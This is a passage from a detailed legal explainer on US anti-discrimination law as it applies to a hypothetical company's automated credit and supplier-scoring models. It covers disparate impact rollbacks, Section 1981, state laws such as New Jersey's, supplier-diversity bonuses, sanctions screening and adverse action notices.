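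Some inputs, such as a browser set to Spanish, are much more closely linked to a protected trait than a postal code is. California's Unruh Act protects primary language directly, so a customer there may not need to argue about proxies.

The rule on intent also limits how Larkmoor can fix a disparity. If it refused Latino-owned restaurants only above 35 percent risk but everyone else above 30 percent, it would be treating applicants differently by ethnicity. The new Regulation B also stops for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit program. Some lenders had used these programs to reach groups with little access to credit.

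### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to review their rules, but it could not amend a statute or stop a private lawsuit. Agencies are at different stages of responding.

| Federal action | Status | What it leaves in place |
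|---|---|---|
| Justice Department rule for recipients of federal money | Final, December 2025 | The ban on intentional discrimination |
| Housing department's disparate-impact rule | Repeal proposed January 14, 2026 | The Fair Housing Act and the *Inclusive Communities* ruling |
| Regulation B | Final rule published April 22, 2026; effective July 21, 2026; two lawsuits filed | Disparate-treatment claims; state law |
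| Federal Trade Commission enforcement | Commission stopped bringing impact claims by August 2026 | Private lawsuits; state enforcement |

*Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (National Apartment Association, 2026) describes the Justice Department's change, which matters only to companies and institutions that receive federal funds. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports a decision that is more relevant to Larkmoor, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces federal credit-discrimination law against companies like it.

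The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact rule without a replacement. According to HUD (2026), its version of the test serves little purpose because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and withdrawal would not change anyone's rights or obligations. The claim about rights and obligations is mostly right, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision binds lower courts with or without a rule. But landlords and lenders would lose a written statement of who must prove what, and customers would have to rely on the version of the test their local courts apply. In NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), civil-rights groups urged the department to keep the rule.

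The change to Regulation B is the only credit rule change that is both final and being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, to overturn it. This is the second suit over the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a rule, so the new text applies unless a court blocks it.

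Lenders also have some protection if the challengers win, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act shields a creditor that acts in good faith in line with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That should help Larkmoor against a federal claim over refusals it makes while the new text is in force, but it would not help against a claim under state law.

### The arguments over impact liability

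The legal dispute is over the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other listed traits. The CFPB argues that this language concerns motive, and that Congress uses phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" when it wants a law to cover results. It also points out that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, took the effects test entirely from committee reports and not from the statute.

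The Fair Housing Act gives opponents a good answer. Its section on mortgages and other real-estate transactions also bans discrimination "because of" race without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court allowed impact claims under it in *Inclusive Communities*. The bureau replies that the same section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. That is a fair distinction, though the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it wrote the original section.

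The legislative history favors the opponents more clearly. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited *Griggs*. Appeals courts have said little. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, accepted impact claims in 1982. A Fifth Circuit decision did too, but the Supreme Court vacated it on other grounds. Two other circuits assumed such claims were allowed without deciding the question. The bureau's textual argument is respectable, but a court that cares about what Congress intended in 1976 could easily reject it.

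On policy, supporters of impact liability argue that intent is often impossible to prove, and that automated models make the problem worse. Larkmoor's model can refuse Latino restaurant owners at a higher rate without anyone at the company intending it. Without an impact claim, the company has no legal reason to look for the bank-balance model, even though it would cost almost nothing. Supporters also cite evidence of continuing disparities. Rouzer refers to a New York attorney general's report that found higher mortgage denial rates for applicants of color even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. Such comparisons can miss other differences between borrowers, but that is a reason to have the second and third steps, not to ignore the disparities.

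Critics believe the test pushes companies toward the conduct the law forbids, because a lender that fears a lawsuit over its approval rates may start adjusting them by race. The bureau cites the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which began when the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well. The Court held that discarding the exam was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument in a lawsuit against New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

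This objection is strong against quotas and separate cut-offs, but weaker against the third step as Larkmoor would apply it, because the bank-balance model uses one formula and one cut-off for every applicant. Opponents of the new rule also told the bureau that it had given no examples of creditors balancing their approvals by race, and that giving one applicant a loan, unlike a university place or a promotion, doesn't usually deprive another applicant of one. Still, *Ricci* leaves some doubt about how far a company may go when it picks a model partly for its racial results.

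The other main objection is cost. Critics say legal uncertainty discourages lenders from trying new models, including ones that would approve more people. The evidence for this is thin. GAO's review of the rule, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), notes that the bureau expected compliance costs to fall but had no data to quantify the savings. The bureau also expected some consumers to face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. The savings may be small, since mortgage lenders still have to comply with the Fair Housing Act and all lenders have to comply with state law.

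### Massachusetts, Colorado and Texas

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 confirming that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in lending, housing and other fields, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). Massachusetts had already enforced such protections.

In July 2025, the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the *cohort default rate*, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have attended colleges with high rates, so using the rate lowered their chances of approval and worsened their terms. The rate worked much like Larkmoor's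 postal code, but was based on applicants' fellow students rather than their neighbors.

The state also said that Earnest's automatic rejection of applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents risked discrimination by national origin. It alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on inconsistent past decisions by its staff, and had sent some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its models, test them for unfair results, tighten its internal controls and report its progress to the attorney general.

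No court ruled on these claims, and Earnest never had to argue in public that default rates predict repayment. The case rested on federal credit law and the state's ban on unfair business practices. After the change to Regulation B, a similar case would rely more on the state law, which the federal bureau cannot rewrite. The main lesson for Larkmoor is that a state may treat the failure to test a model as a violation in itself.

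Colorado regulates insurers more directly through a 2021 law that bars them from using outside consumer data, such as shopping habits or credit information, or models built on that data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Unlike the traditional insurance standard, the law prohibits using even a factor that predicts claims if it correlates with a protected trait and produces a worse outcome for that group than its connection to the insurer's actual losses and costs can justify.

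The state's insurance division started with life insurers in 2023, requiring them to keep an inventory of their models, document how they check for discrimination, and correct what they find. It extended those governance rules to auto and health insurers in October 2025. A 2023 draft rule proposed a statistical test for life insurance. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, compare approval rates by race, and examine individual inputs if it found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points. If Larkmoor sold life insurance, its 18-point gap would require it to examine those inputs.

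Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A violation that the company cannot fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

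The words "by itself" leave room for statistics alongside other evidence. If Larkmoor refused Latino-owned restaurants in Houston at twice the rate of others, the gap alone would not violate the act, but the gap together with the manager's complaint about "that part of town" might. The act also does not change other laws, so a Houston landlord whose screening software has an unjustified disparate impact can still lose a case under the federal Fair Housing Act.

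## Discrimination in choosing and paying suppliers

If Larkmoor's supplier model drops a machine shop from the approved list, the shop's main federal protection is Section 1981, which covers only race and requires proof of intent. Credit, housing and public-accommodation laws don't apply because they protect people who borrow, rent or buy, and federal employment law doesn't apply because the shop is not an employee. Some states protect suppliers more broadly, and New Jersey's protection is especially broad.

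### Who can sue under Section 1981

Section 1981 protects the right to "make and enforce contracts" (govinfo, *Equal rights under the law*). In 1989 the Supreme Court read those words to exclude some discrimination that happens after the parties sign. *42 U.S.C. § 1981’s Contract Clause* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that Congress responded in 1991 by amending the statute to also cover the terms, performance and termination of a contract.

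It therefore covers payment. Suppose software decides whether Larkmoor pays each invoice after 30 or 60 days, and a manager puts Mexican American owners on 60 days because "they won't complain". Such a supplier, if it borrows at 12 percent a year, loses about $2,000 by waiting an extra month for $200,000. It could sue for that loss even though Larkmoor kept buying from it.

White owners can also sue under the Supreme Court's ruling in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976), which is now the basis for most challenges to supplier-diversity programs. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Court allowed a claim based on Arab ancestry but said the statute does not cover discrimination based solely on religion or country of origin. A Lebanese American baker could sue Larkmoor for rejecting him because he is Arab, but not for rejecting him only because he is Muslim or was born in Beirut.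 The statute also does not cover sex discrimination.

The plaintiff is usually the company that holds the contract. In *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a Black businessman could not sue over his corporation's contracts because he had no rights under them himself. Lower courts, however, let corporations sue over discrimination against their owners. Dana Ruiz, who repairs mixers for Larkmoor as a sole proprietor, would sue in her own name. If she had set up a limited liability company to hold the contract, the company would have to sue.

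Section 1981 has no exemption for small businesses and doesn't require plaintiffs to complain to an agency before suing. According to the Congressional Research Service, a successful plaintiff can recover compensation and sometimes punitive damages, and the statute also prohibits retaliation. If Larkmoor dropped a supplier for complaining about racial bias, the supplier would have a second claim.

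### What a rejected supplier must prove about a model

The intent requirement comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *General Building Contractors Association, Inc. v. Pennsylvania* (1982). About 1,400 construction employers in the Philadelphia area had agreed to hire operating engineers only through a union's referral list. The union deliberately kept many minority workers off the list and gave others short, badly paid jobs. The trial court held the employers liable even though it found that, as a group, they neither intended the discrimination nor knew about it.

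The Supreme Court reversed because the employers themselves had no discriminatory intent. It held that they were not liable for the actions of a union they didn't control, and that the statute didn't require them to guarantee that the union would treat workers fairly.

Larkmoor could rely on that ruling if it licensed a scoring tool whose vendor had secretly marked down Black-owned firms. The comparison is imperfect, because Larkmoor chooses its vendor and can change the tool's settings. A vendor that works under Larkmoor's close control may be its agent, which would make Larkmoor responsible. If Larkmoor kept using the tool after discovering the markdown, a supplier would have much better evidence of Larkmoor's own intent.

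A supplier must also show that race changed the outcome, which is the test from *Comcast*. In that case, a network owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen had tried for years to get Comcast to carry its channels. Comcast said it refused because of weak demand and limited capacity. The appeals court would have let the lawsuit proceed if the network alleged that race was one motive among several, but the Supreme Court rejected that standard. The plaintiff's burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit, according to SCOTUSblog's *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media*.

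The ruling is hard on suppliers because they must allege facts supporting this claim before they can demand the company's records. The American Constitution Society's *A Major Step Backwards for Civil Rights*, by the lawyer who argued for Allen's network in the appeals court, criticizes the decision. A secret model makes those facts harder to find, since a rejected supplier may know its score but not the inputs, and an incorporated supplier has no right to see them under state privacy laws. It would need other evidence to start with, such as a buyer's emails or a white-owned rival that kept its contract despite a worse delivery record.

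If the case gets past that stage, the model can become the supplier's best witness, because an expert can rerun it. Suppose Larkmoor starts each supplier at 100 points and makes these deductions:

| | Tran Metalworks | Ortega Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | −12 | −18 |
| Defects | −9 | −9 |
| Price | −6 | −6 |
| Financial trouble | −10 | −10 |
| Neighborhood | −5 | −5 |
| Score | 58 | 52 |
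| Score without the neighborhood deduction | 63 | 57 |

Larkmoor drops both firms because they score below 60. If software found the neighborhood deduction by searching old records, and nobody chose or kept it because of race, both firms lose under Section 1981. If a manager added it to push out Vietnamese- and Latino-owned shops, both firms can prove intent, but only Tran can show that it would have kept its place without the deduction, because Ortega would have scored below 60 anyway. Tran's late deliveries also lowered its score, but that doesn't defeat its claim, because race need not be the only cause.

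A competition for a single contract is harder to reconstruct. Removing the deduction may raise several bidders' scores at once, and a firm that moves from fifth place to second still loses. The expert therefore needs every bidder's data.

Ortega could also argue that Larkmoor denied it an equal chance to compete, whatever the result. Justice Ginsburg supported a similar view in *Comcast*, where Allen's network said it had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on pointless tasks that Comcast demanded. The Court left the question to the lower courts (Howe, 2020, *Court sends race-discrimination case back to lower courts*). The argument fits the statute's promise of the "same right" to make contracts, but Ortega's damages might be little more than the cost of bidding.

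### State laws on refusals to do business

Several states prohibit businesses from refusing to deal with someone because of a protected trait. Many of these laws date from the 1970s, when the Arab League was boycotting Israel and some foreign buyers asked American companies to certify that they had no Jewish owners or suppliers.

| Law | Conduct | Traits | Is disparate impact enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
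| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Refusing to buy from, contract with or otherwise do business with someone | A long list that includes race, nationality, sex, age and disability | Yes, under the state's 2025 rules |
| California's Unruh Act, section 51.5 | Refusing to buy from or contract with someone in the state, or otherwise discriminating | The same list as for customers | Generally no |
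| New York Human Rights Law | Boycotts, blacklists and other discrimination in trade | A long list that includes race, creed, national origin and sex | Unsettled |
| Minnesota Human Rights Act | Refusing to contract, or discriminating in basic terms | Race, color, national origin, sex, sexual orientation and disability | No |

New Jersey's *Law Against Discrimination* (New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, 2024) prohibits refusing to buy from a firm because of the protected traits of the supplier or of its stockholders, officers, employees, suppliers or customers. It applies to "any person", so small buyers have no exemption. It also covers sex discrimination, which Section 1981 does not. In *J.T.'s Tire Service v. United Rentals* (2010), a state appeals court let a tire supplier sue under this provision after its owner alleged that a branch manager had stopped buying from it because she rejected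 his sexual advances.

The provision offers less protection against discrimination in payment because it is worded in terms of refusing to do business. A supplier that keeps its contract but is paid more slowly may have a better claim under Section 1981 if it can prove intentional racial discrimination.

New Jersey has also had detailed rules on disparate impact since December 15, 2025. The state Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) have a separate subchapter on contracting. They apply the usual three-step test to suppliers' claims, but in housing cases they require the landlord or lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

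The rules give the example of a contractor that refuses bids from an area where most residents are people of color, which closely resembles Larkmoor's neighborhood deduction. Another example is a contractor that finds new subcontractors by word of mouth among its existing ones, who are mostly white. A model that gives points for recommendations from current suppliers can have the same effect.

Suppose 60 New Jersey firms bid to supply Larkmoor, and its model approves 24 of 40 white-owned firms (60 percent) and 8 of 20 minority-owned firms (40 percent). The ratio of those rates is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. That threshold comes from the federal hiring guidelines, and it carries more weight here than in credit because the contracting rules incorporate those guidelines, though only as guidance. But the sample is small, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time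 in six. A supplier would want several years of bids, or a rerun of the model showing that the neighborhood deduction caused the gap.

If the supplier succeeds at that step, Larkmoor might show that firms in some neighborhoods deliver late because of traffic. The supplier could then propose that Larkmoor measure each firm's actual delivery times instead, which would cost Larkmoor $6,000 a year. The draft rules required an alternative to be "equally effective", but the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights deleted the phrase and explained that an alternative can take somewhat more labor, time or money. Larkmoor would therefore have trouble defending the neighborhood deduction on cost alone.

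The rules mention automated tools by name only in the context of employment. Civil-liberties groups asked the agency to cover other uses, and it replied that the rules already apply to automated tools "in all contexts covered by" the state's discrimination law. That reply is not part of the rules, but the subchapter on contracting covers any "selection criteria", which should include a supplier score. The agency declined to require companies to tell people about their use of these tools.

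New Jersey also differs from Section 1981 in how it treats companies that use a vendor's product. A company must take reasonable steps to make sure the product complies. Commenters feared that an example in the draft would excuse any company that had taken such steps, so the agency removed it and said that a company can still be liable if the product discriminates. Larkmoor therefore could not avoid liability just because it did not know about the discrimination, as the Philadelphia employers did under Section 1981.

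A Newark supplier would first have to persuade a court that New Jersey law governs a decision Larkmoor made in Denver. Business groups also dispute the agency's authority, and the mortgage bankers' lawsuit could weaken the rules. The agency answers that state courts have recognized disparate-impact claims for nearly 50 years. Even if a court struck down the rules, the statute would still prohibit intentional refusals.

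### Extra points for minority-owned suppliers

Suppose Larkmoor wants more minority-owned suppliers and adds five points to the score of any firm that is at least 51 percent minority-owned. Tran's score rises from 58 to 63. Kessler Steel, a white-owned rival, scores 61 and loses a contract to Tran.

Kessler has a much easier Section 1981 case than most rejected suppliers. Race is an explicit input, so Kessler doesn't have to infer intent from emails. Without the five points, Kessler would have beaten Tran by three. Larkmoor's good motives are not a defense in themselves, because liability depends on whether the company treated Kessler differently because of race.

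The leading private case is *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024). The Fearless Fund, an Atlanta venture-capital firm, ran a contest that awarded $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. A federal appeals court held 2–1 that the contest probably violated Section 1981. The fund argued that its grants were charitable giving protected by the First Amendment, but the majority held that the contest rules created a contract. Larkmoor could not argue that an order for ovens was charitable giving. The fund closed the contest in a settlement that September, so the courts never issued a final judgment.

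The Fearless Fund excluded other applicants completely, while Larkmoor only adds points. That difference may help Larkmoor under an older line of cases, including *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), where the Supreme Court allowed an employer to consider sex as one factor in correcting a clear imbalance in its workforce. But a firm that loses by less than the bonus would have won without it, so for that firm the bonus is an absolute bar. Race was also one factor among many in the Harvard and University of North Carolina admissions programs that the Court ruled against in 2023.

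That ruling concerned universities, but judges have begun to apply it to public contracts. On July 28, 2026, a federal judge blocked Houston's program that set aside some city contracts for minority-owned businesses. Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Houston’s minority contracting program*, reports that the judge described the decision as the first to apply the 2023 ruling to a city program of this kind. Zuvanich (2026), in *Houston’s decades-old program awarding city contracts to minority-owned businesses is ruled unconstitutional*, reports that the plaintiffs were a white couple with landscaping businesses. The judge applied the Constitution's equal-protection guarantee, which does not bind private companies. Larkmoor still has reason to worry, because the Supreme Court has said that Section 1981 prohibits racial classifications that would violate that guarantee.

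The federal government aims to direct at least 10 percent of its transportation grant spending to "disadvantaged business enterprises". It used to presume that women and members of listed racial groups were disadvantaged, but an interim rule ended that presumption on October 3, 2025. Each owner now has to prove disadvantage individually, including owners who already had a certificate. A company that gives suppliers points for this certificate is therefore no longer using a direct label for race or sex, although private certificates of minority ownership are still such labels.

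Companies that sell to the government face a further risk. Executive Order 14173, signed in January 2025, requires federal contractors to certify that they have no diversity programs that violate federal discrimination law. A false certification can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, so Larkmoor's five-point bonus could become far more expensive if it sold ovens to an army base. Law360's *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute* reports that 19 states and Washington, D.C., have asked a federal judge in Maryland to throw out agencies' implementation of an order that makes contractors agree not to engage in "racially discriminatory" diversity activities. A win for the states would reduce the contractual risk but would not change Section 1981.

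The Supreme Court held in *McDonald* that Section 1981 protects white people as well as Black people, and the current Court seems unlikely to adopt a narrower reading. Defenders of these programs still have a forceful moral argument for one. Congress passed the statute in 1866 to give freed slaves the same economic rights as white citizens, and the Fearless Fund's supporters considered it perverse to use it against grants for Black women, who receive less than 1 percent of venture capital.

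Their legal argument is stronger. When business groups said the 2023 admissions ruling undermined New Jersey's rules, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights replied that the ruling concerned higher education and did not overturn *Johnson*. The state's rules let a company cite diversity as a legitimate interest when it defends a neutral practice against a disparate-impact claim. But the agency said this does not affect disparate-treatment claims, so citing diversity would not excuse the five-point bonus. Minnesota's law expressly permits "positive action plans", but a state cannot waive a federal claim.

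Defenders also point out that past scores may reflect bias, which is a good reason to check the records. Suppose Larkmoor's buyers marked Tran late after an hour but gave long-standing suppliers a day. Applying the same standard to everyone might cut Tran's deduction for late deliveries from 12 points to 6, raising its score to 64. Tran would then keep its place without any racial bonus, and Kessler would have no claim if Larkmoor corrected every supplier's record in the same way.

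Larkmoor can also advertise contracts more widely, split large orders so that small firms can bid, or give points for small size. These measures are much safer because they're open to everyone, but they are not completely safe. In a July 2025 memorandum, the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money against neutral criteria chosen as proxies for race. A federal appeals court was more permissive in 2023, when it upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions changes even though officials had hoped they would increase diversity. A small-business preference with a genuine commercial purpose, such as reducing dependence on two large manufacturers, should be easier to defend than one designed to reach a racial target.

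### Security checks and ethnic discrimination

Federal law sometimes requires Larkmoor to ask who owns a supplier or where it operates. Sanctions rules prohibit deals with people and companies on a Treasury Department list, and with any company in which listed people together own at least 50 percent. If one listed person owns 30 percent of a valve maker and another owns 25 percent, Larkmoor cannot buy from it, even if the valve maker itself is not listed.

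Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officials presume that goods made even partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a listed company, involved forced labor. The importer can bring the goods in only by showing with clear and convincing evidence that no forced labor was involved, or by showing that the goods have no connection to the region or a listed company. If Larkmoor imports steel pans, it may need to trace where the steel came from.

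The Justice Department's data-security rule restricts contracts that would give certain foreign parties access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It took effect in April 2025, and its main auditing duties took effect that October. For financial data, which includes purchase histories, the threshold is 10,000 people, so Larkmoor has to consider the rule before it hires an analytics company to study its website sales. The restrictions apply if the company is based in China or another listed country, or if such a country or other restricted parties own at least half of it. They also cover individuals who live in those countries, but generally not a Chinese citizen who lives in Denver.

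These rules turn on ownership shares, addresses and the origin of goods. None of them tells Larkmoor to score an owner's ethnicity.

| Question in the supplier model | Does federal law require it? | Discrimination risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do people on the sanctions list own half the company? | Yes, in effect | Low, if Larkmoor checks all suppliers alike |
| Did any part of the product come from Xinjiang? | Yes, for imports | Low |
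| Would a company in China receive bulk customer data? | Yes | Low |
| Is an owner who lives in the United States a Chinese citizen? | Generally no | High in New Jersey; courts disagree under Section 1981 |
| Does the owner have a Chinese surname or speak Mandarin? | No | High under Section 1981 and state law |

The risk grows when a company goes beyond the federal requirement. Suppose Larkmoor avoids any supplier with a Chinese shareholder, and rejects a Newark pan maker because a Chinese citizen living in Jersey City owns 10 percent of it. No sanctions or data rule requires Larkmoor to do this, and New Jersey prohibits refusing to do business with a company because of a stockholder's nationality.

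Larkmoor might point to the statute's policy clause. According to hopb.co's *New Jersey · State law*, the clause permits "legitimate distinctions between citizens and aliens" that federal law requires or the national interest makes necessary. Larkmoor would have a strong defense if federal law prohibited the purchase, because federal law would override the state's. Its defense is weak here because the federal government set its ownership test at 50 percent, and a private buyer would struggle to show that the national interest requires a threshold of zero.

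Larkmoor should also read the contracts its customers ask it to sign. A New Jersey statute prohibits contracts that require a company to discriminate by nationality or to certify that it has not dealt with people of a particular nationality. If a hotel chain asks Larkmoor to confirm that none of its suppliers employs Chinese citizens, accepting the clause could violate the statute even if Larkmoor never drops a supplier. A promise to comply with federal sanctions would serve the clause's legitimate purpose without violating the statute.

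Name-matching software causes problems more often. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a credit bureau's product that compared only first and last names with the sanctions list. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after the product flagged him as a possible match, though he was not the person on the list. The case concerned credit-reporting law, but the same method could exclude many suppliers with common Arabic, Chinese or Spanish names.

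Larkmoor can reduce that risk by treating a match as a reason to compare birth dates, addresses and ownership records. Once it has cleared a supplier, it should remove the flag from the supplier model. If it keeps deducting points from cleared firms because their owners' names "sound risky", the deductions no longer serve sanctions screening and give the owners direct evidence of ethnic discrimination.

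## Reasons owed after a refusal based on credit or a consumer report

A restaurant that Larkmoor refuses credit can ask why, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give specific principal reasons, whereas a supplier that Larkmoor drops may have to sue to learn how the model scored it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a company that turns someone down partly because of a consumer report to tell that person and name the agency that supplied the report.

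Lawyers call both documents *adverse action notices*, and one refusal can trigger both. Applicants learn what counted against them from the credit act's reasons, and the credit-report notice helps them find and correct errors in the data. Colorado and California will also require notices for some automated decisions from January 1, 2027.

### How the rules reach businesses

Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, Larkmoor is a creditor because it lets restaurants pay after delivery, even if it adds no finance charge.

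A refusal is an adverse action, and so is a $5,000 limit for a restaurant that asked for $15,000, unless the restaurant accepts the smaller amount. Larkmoor owes no notice when it blocks an order that would exceed a buyer's existing limit, but it does owe one if it rejects the buyer's application for a higher limit. It also owes no notice when it closes the account of a buyer who is behind on payments. If the buyer has since caught up and Larkmoor closes the account because of the old late payments, it generally has to give notice.

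The timing and content depend on who applies and for what, as the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out:

| Applicant | Deadline for the decision | What the creditor must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 30 days after a complete application | Written notice, with either the reasons or an explanation of the right to request them within 60 days |
| Business with revenue of $1 million or less in its last fiscal year, except for trade credit | 30 days after a complete application | The same, but the creditor may announce the decision orally and may explain the right to reasons on the application form |
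| Business with revenue above $1 million, or any business seeking trade credit | A reasonable time; 30 days is always acceptable | Oral or written notice of the decision; written reasons if the applicant requests them in writing within 60 days |

Trade credit generally means that a seller finances purchases of its own goods. Every restaurant that buys from Larkmoor on account is therefore in the last row, even a café with revenue of $300,000. If the café borrowed from a bank to buy the same oven, it would be in the second row. The split dates from amendments Congress passed in 1988 to give business applicants notice of their right to reasons. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, set the $1 million line and put trade credit under the lighter rules.

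The lighter rules have a serious weakness: Larkmoor doesn't have to mention the right to reasons when it refuses the café, so an owner who has never heard of Regulation B may not know to ask. Larkmoor can choose to follow the household rules for everyone, which would be fairer to small buyers and would spare its staff from sorting applicants by type. A creditor that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give all its notices orally, including the reasons, but Larkmoor receives about 600.

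### When Larkmoor checks an owner's personal credit

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports on individuals, so it requires no notice if Larkmoor refuses credit to an incorporated restaurant because of a business-credit report on the restaurant. The act does cover reports on the owner's personal credit.

Dana Ruiz, the sole proprietor who repairs mixers, asks Larkmoor for 60 days' credit to buy spare parts. She would owe the money personally, so Larkmoor may check her credit file. It finds two missed loan payments and refuses. Larkmoor must then give her a credit-report notice, even if she doesn't ask for one.

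The sample wording in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* names the credit bureau and says that the bureau played no part in the decision, and that the applicant can get a free copy of her report within 60 days and dispute any errors. If Larkmoor used a credit score, it must add the score, its date, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

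Because this is trade credit, Ruiz gets Larkmoor's own reasons only if she requests them in writing. If she does, Larkmoor has to tell her that it refused because of delinquent credit obligations. Pointing to the credit bureau or repeating the score's key factors isn't enough. The sample forms for business credit leave out the credit-report notice, so Larkmoor would violate the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it sent Ruiz only the business form. Most courts have held that individuals cannot sue over a missing notice of this kind, so enforcement depends mainly on agencies.

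If Ruiz applies through a limited liability company, the company is the applicant. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2001 that a creditor may check an owner's file if the owner is or will be personally liable, for example as a guarantor. Larkmoor shouldn't check Ruiz's file unless she is liable in this way. If she guarantees the debt, the company can still request reasons, but she may not be entitled to the credit-report notice. This is because the Fair Credit Reporting Act borrows the credit act's definition of adverse action, which protects applicants, and Regulation B counts guarantors as applicants only for its rules on signatures. Larkmoor could still send her the notice at very little cost.

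Larkmoor may require guarantees from the owners of every small corporation that wants credit, but it may not require them only from women or minority owners. It also cannot automatically require an owner's spouse to sign, so it has no routine reason to check the spouse's file.

Larkmoor's legal position is much weaker if it uses Ruiz's file to decide whether to keep her as a repairer. No credit is involved, so the credit act doesn't apply. FTC staff have read the Fair Credit Reporting Act's rules on employment to cover independent contractors. On that reading, Larkmoor needs her written permission before it checks the file and must give her a copy of the report before it ends her contract. Some federal trial courts disagree, but that may not help Larkmoor, because it would then need another lawful purpose for obtaining the file.

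### Choosing the principal reasons

Suppose Larkmoor turns its credit model into a scorecard. Every restaurant starts with 100 points and needs 60 to pass. One applicant loses 40 points for late payments, 25 for a short trading history and 5 for its location, which leaves it with 30.

Larkmoor could just list the largest deductions, but the official commentary describes two methods that compare the applicant with other people. A creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The choice of this *reference applicant* can change the answer:

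| | Late payments | Trading history | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected restaurant | −40 | −25 | −5 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | −12 | −11 | −3 | 74 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 28 | 14 | 2 | 44 |
| Average of those who just passed | −28 | −6 | −4 | 62 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 12 | 19 | 1 | 32 |

Late payments are the main reason when Larkmoor compares the restaurant with all applicants. Trading history comes first when it compares the restaurant with those that barely passed, because many of them are old businesses that also pay late. Both lists would comply, and here they give the same two main reasons in a different order. With 20 factors instead of three, a factor could appear on one list but not the other, since the CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

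Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favor a reference point close to the pass mark. They argue that a notice explains why a creditor refused an application instead of approving it, so it should show where the applicant fell short of approval. That seems right for a restaurant that plans to apply again. The comparison shows that its short trading history is the biggest difference between it and the restaurants that narrowly passed. It would also have to pay more promptly, because it would score only 55 even with no deduction for trading history.

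Location isn't a principal reason here, because the restaurant would have scored only 35 without that deduction. But a second restaurant might lose 10 points for late payments, 26 for trading history and 5 for location, and so score 59. It would have passed with 64 if Larkmoor had ignored its location. Location changed the result, although it looks trivial because the shortfall against those who just passed is only one point. Larkmoor should list it, because a creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

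The company may be tempted to leave location out of the notice, since mentioning it could prompt a discrimination claim and reveal something about how the model works. Congress wanted the duty to give reasons to put that pressure on creditors. Shanklin and colleagues cite legislative history in which lawmakers reasoned that creditors would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions.

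When a scorecard and a person both assess applicants, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the scorecard rejects a restaurant, Larkmoor must give reasons from the scorecard. If the restaurant passes but the credit manager refuses it because of a lawsuit in its file, Larkmoor must give the lawsuit as the reason. If the case is too close for the scorecard to decide and the manager rejects it, the notice must include reasons from both stages.

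### Why a reason from the sample form can mislead

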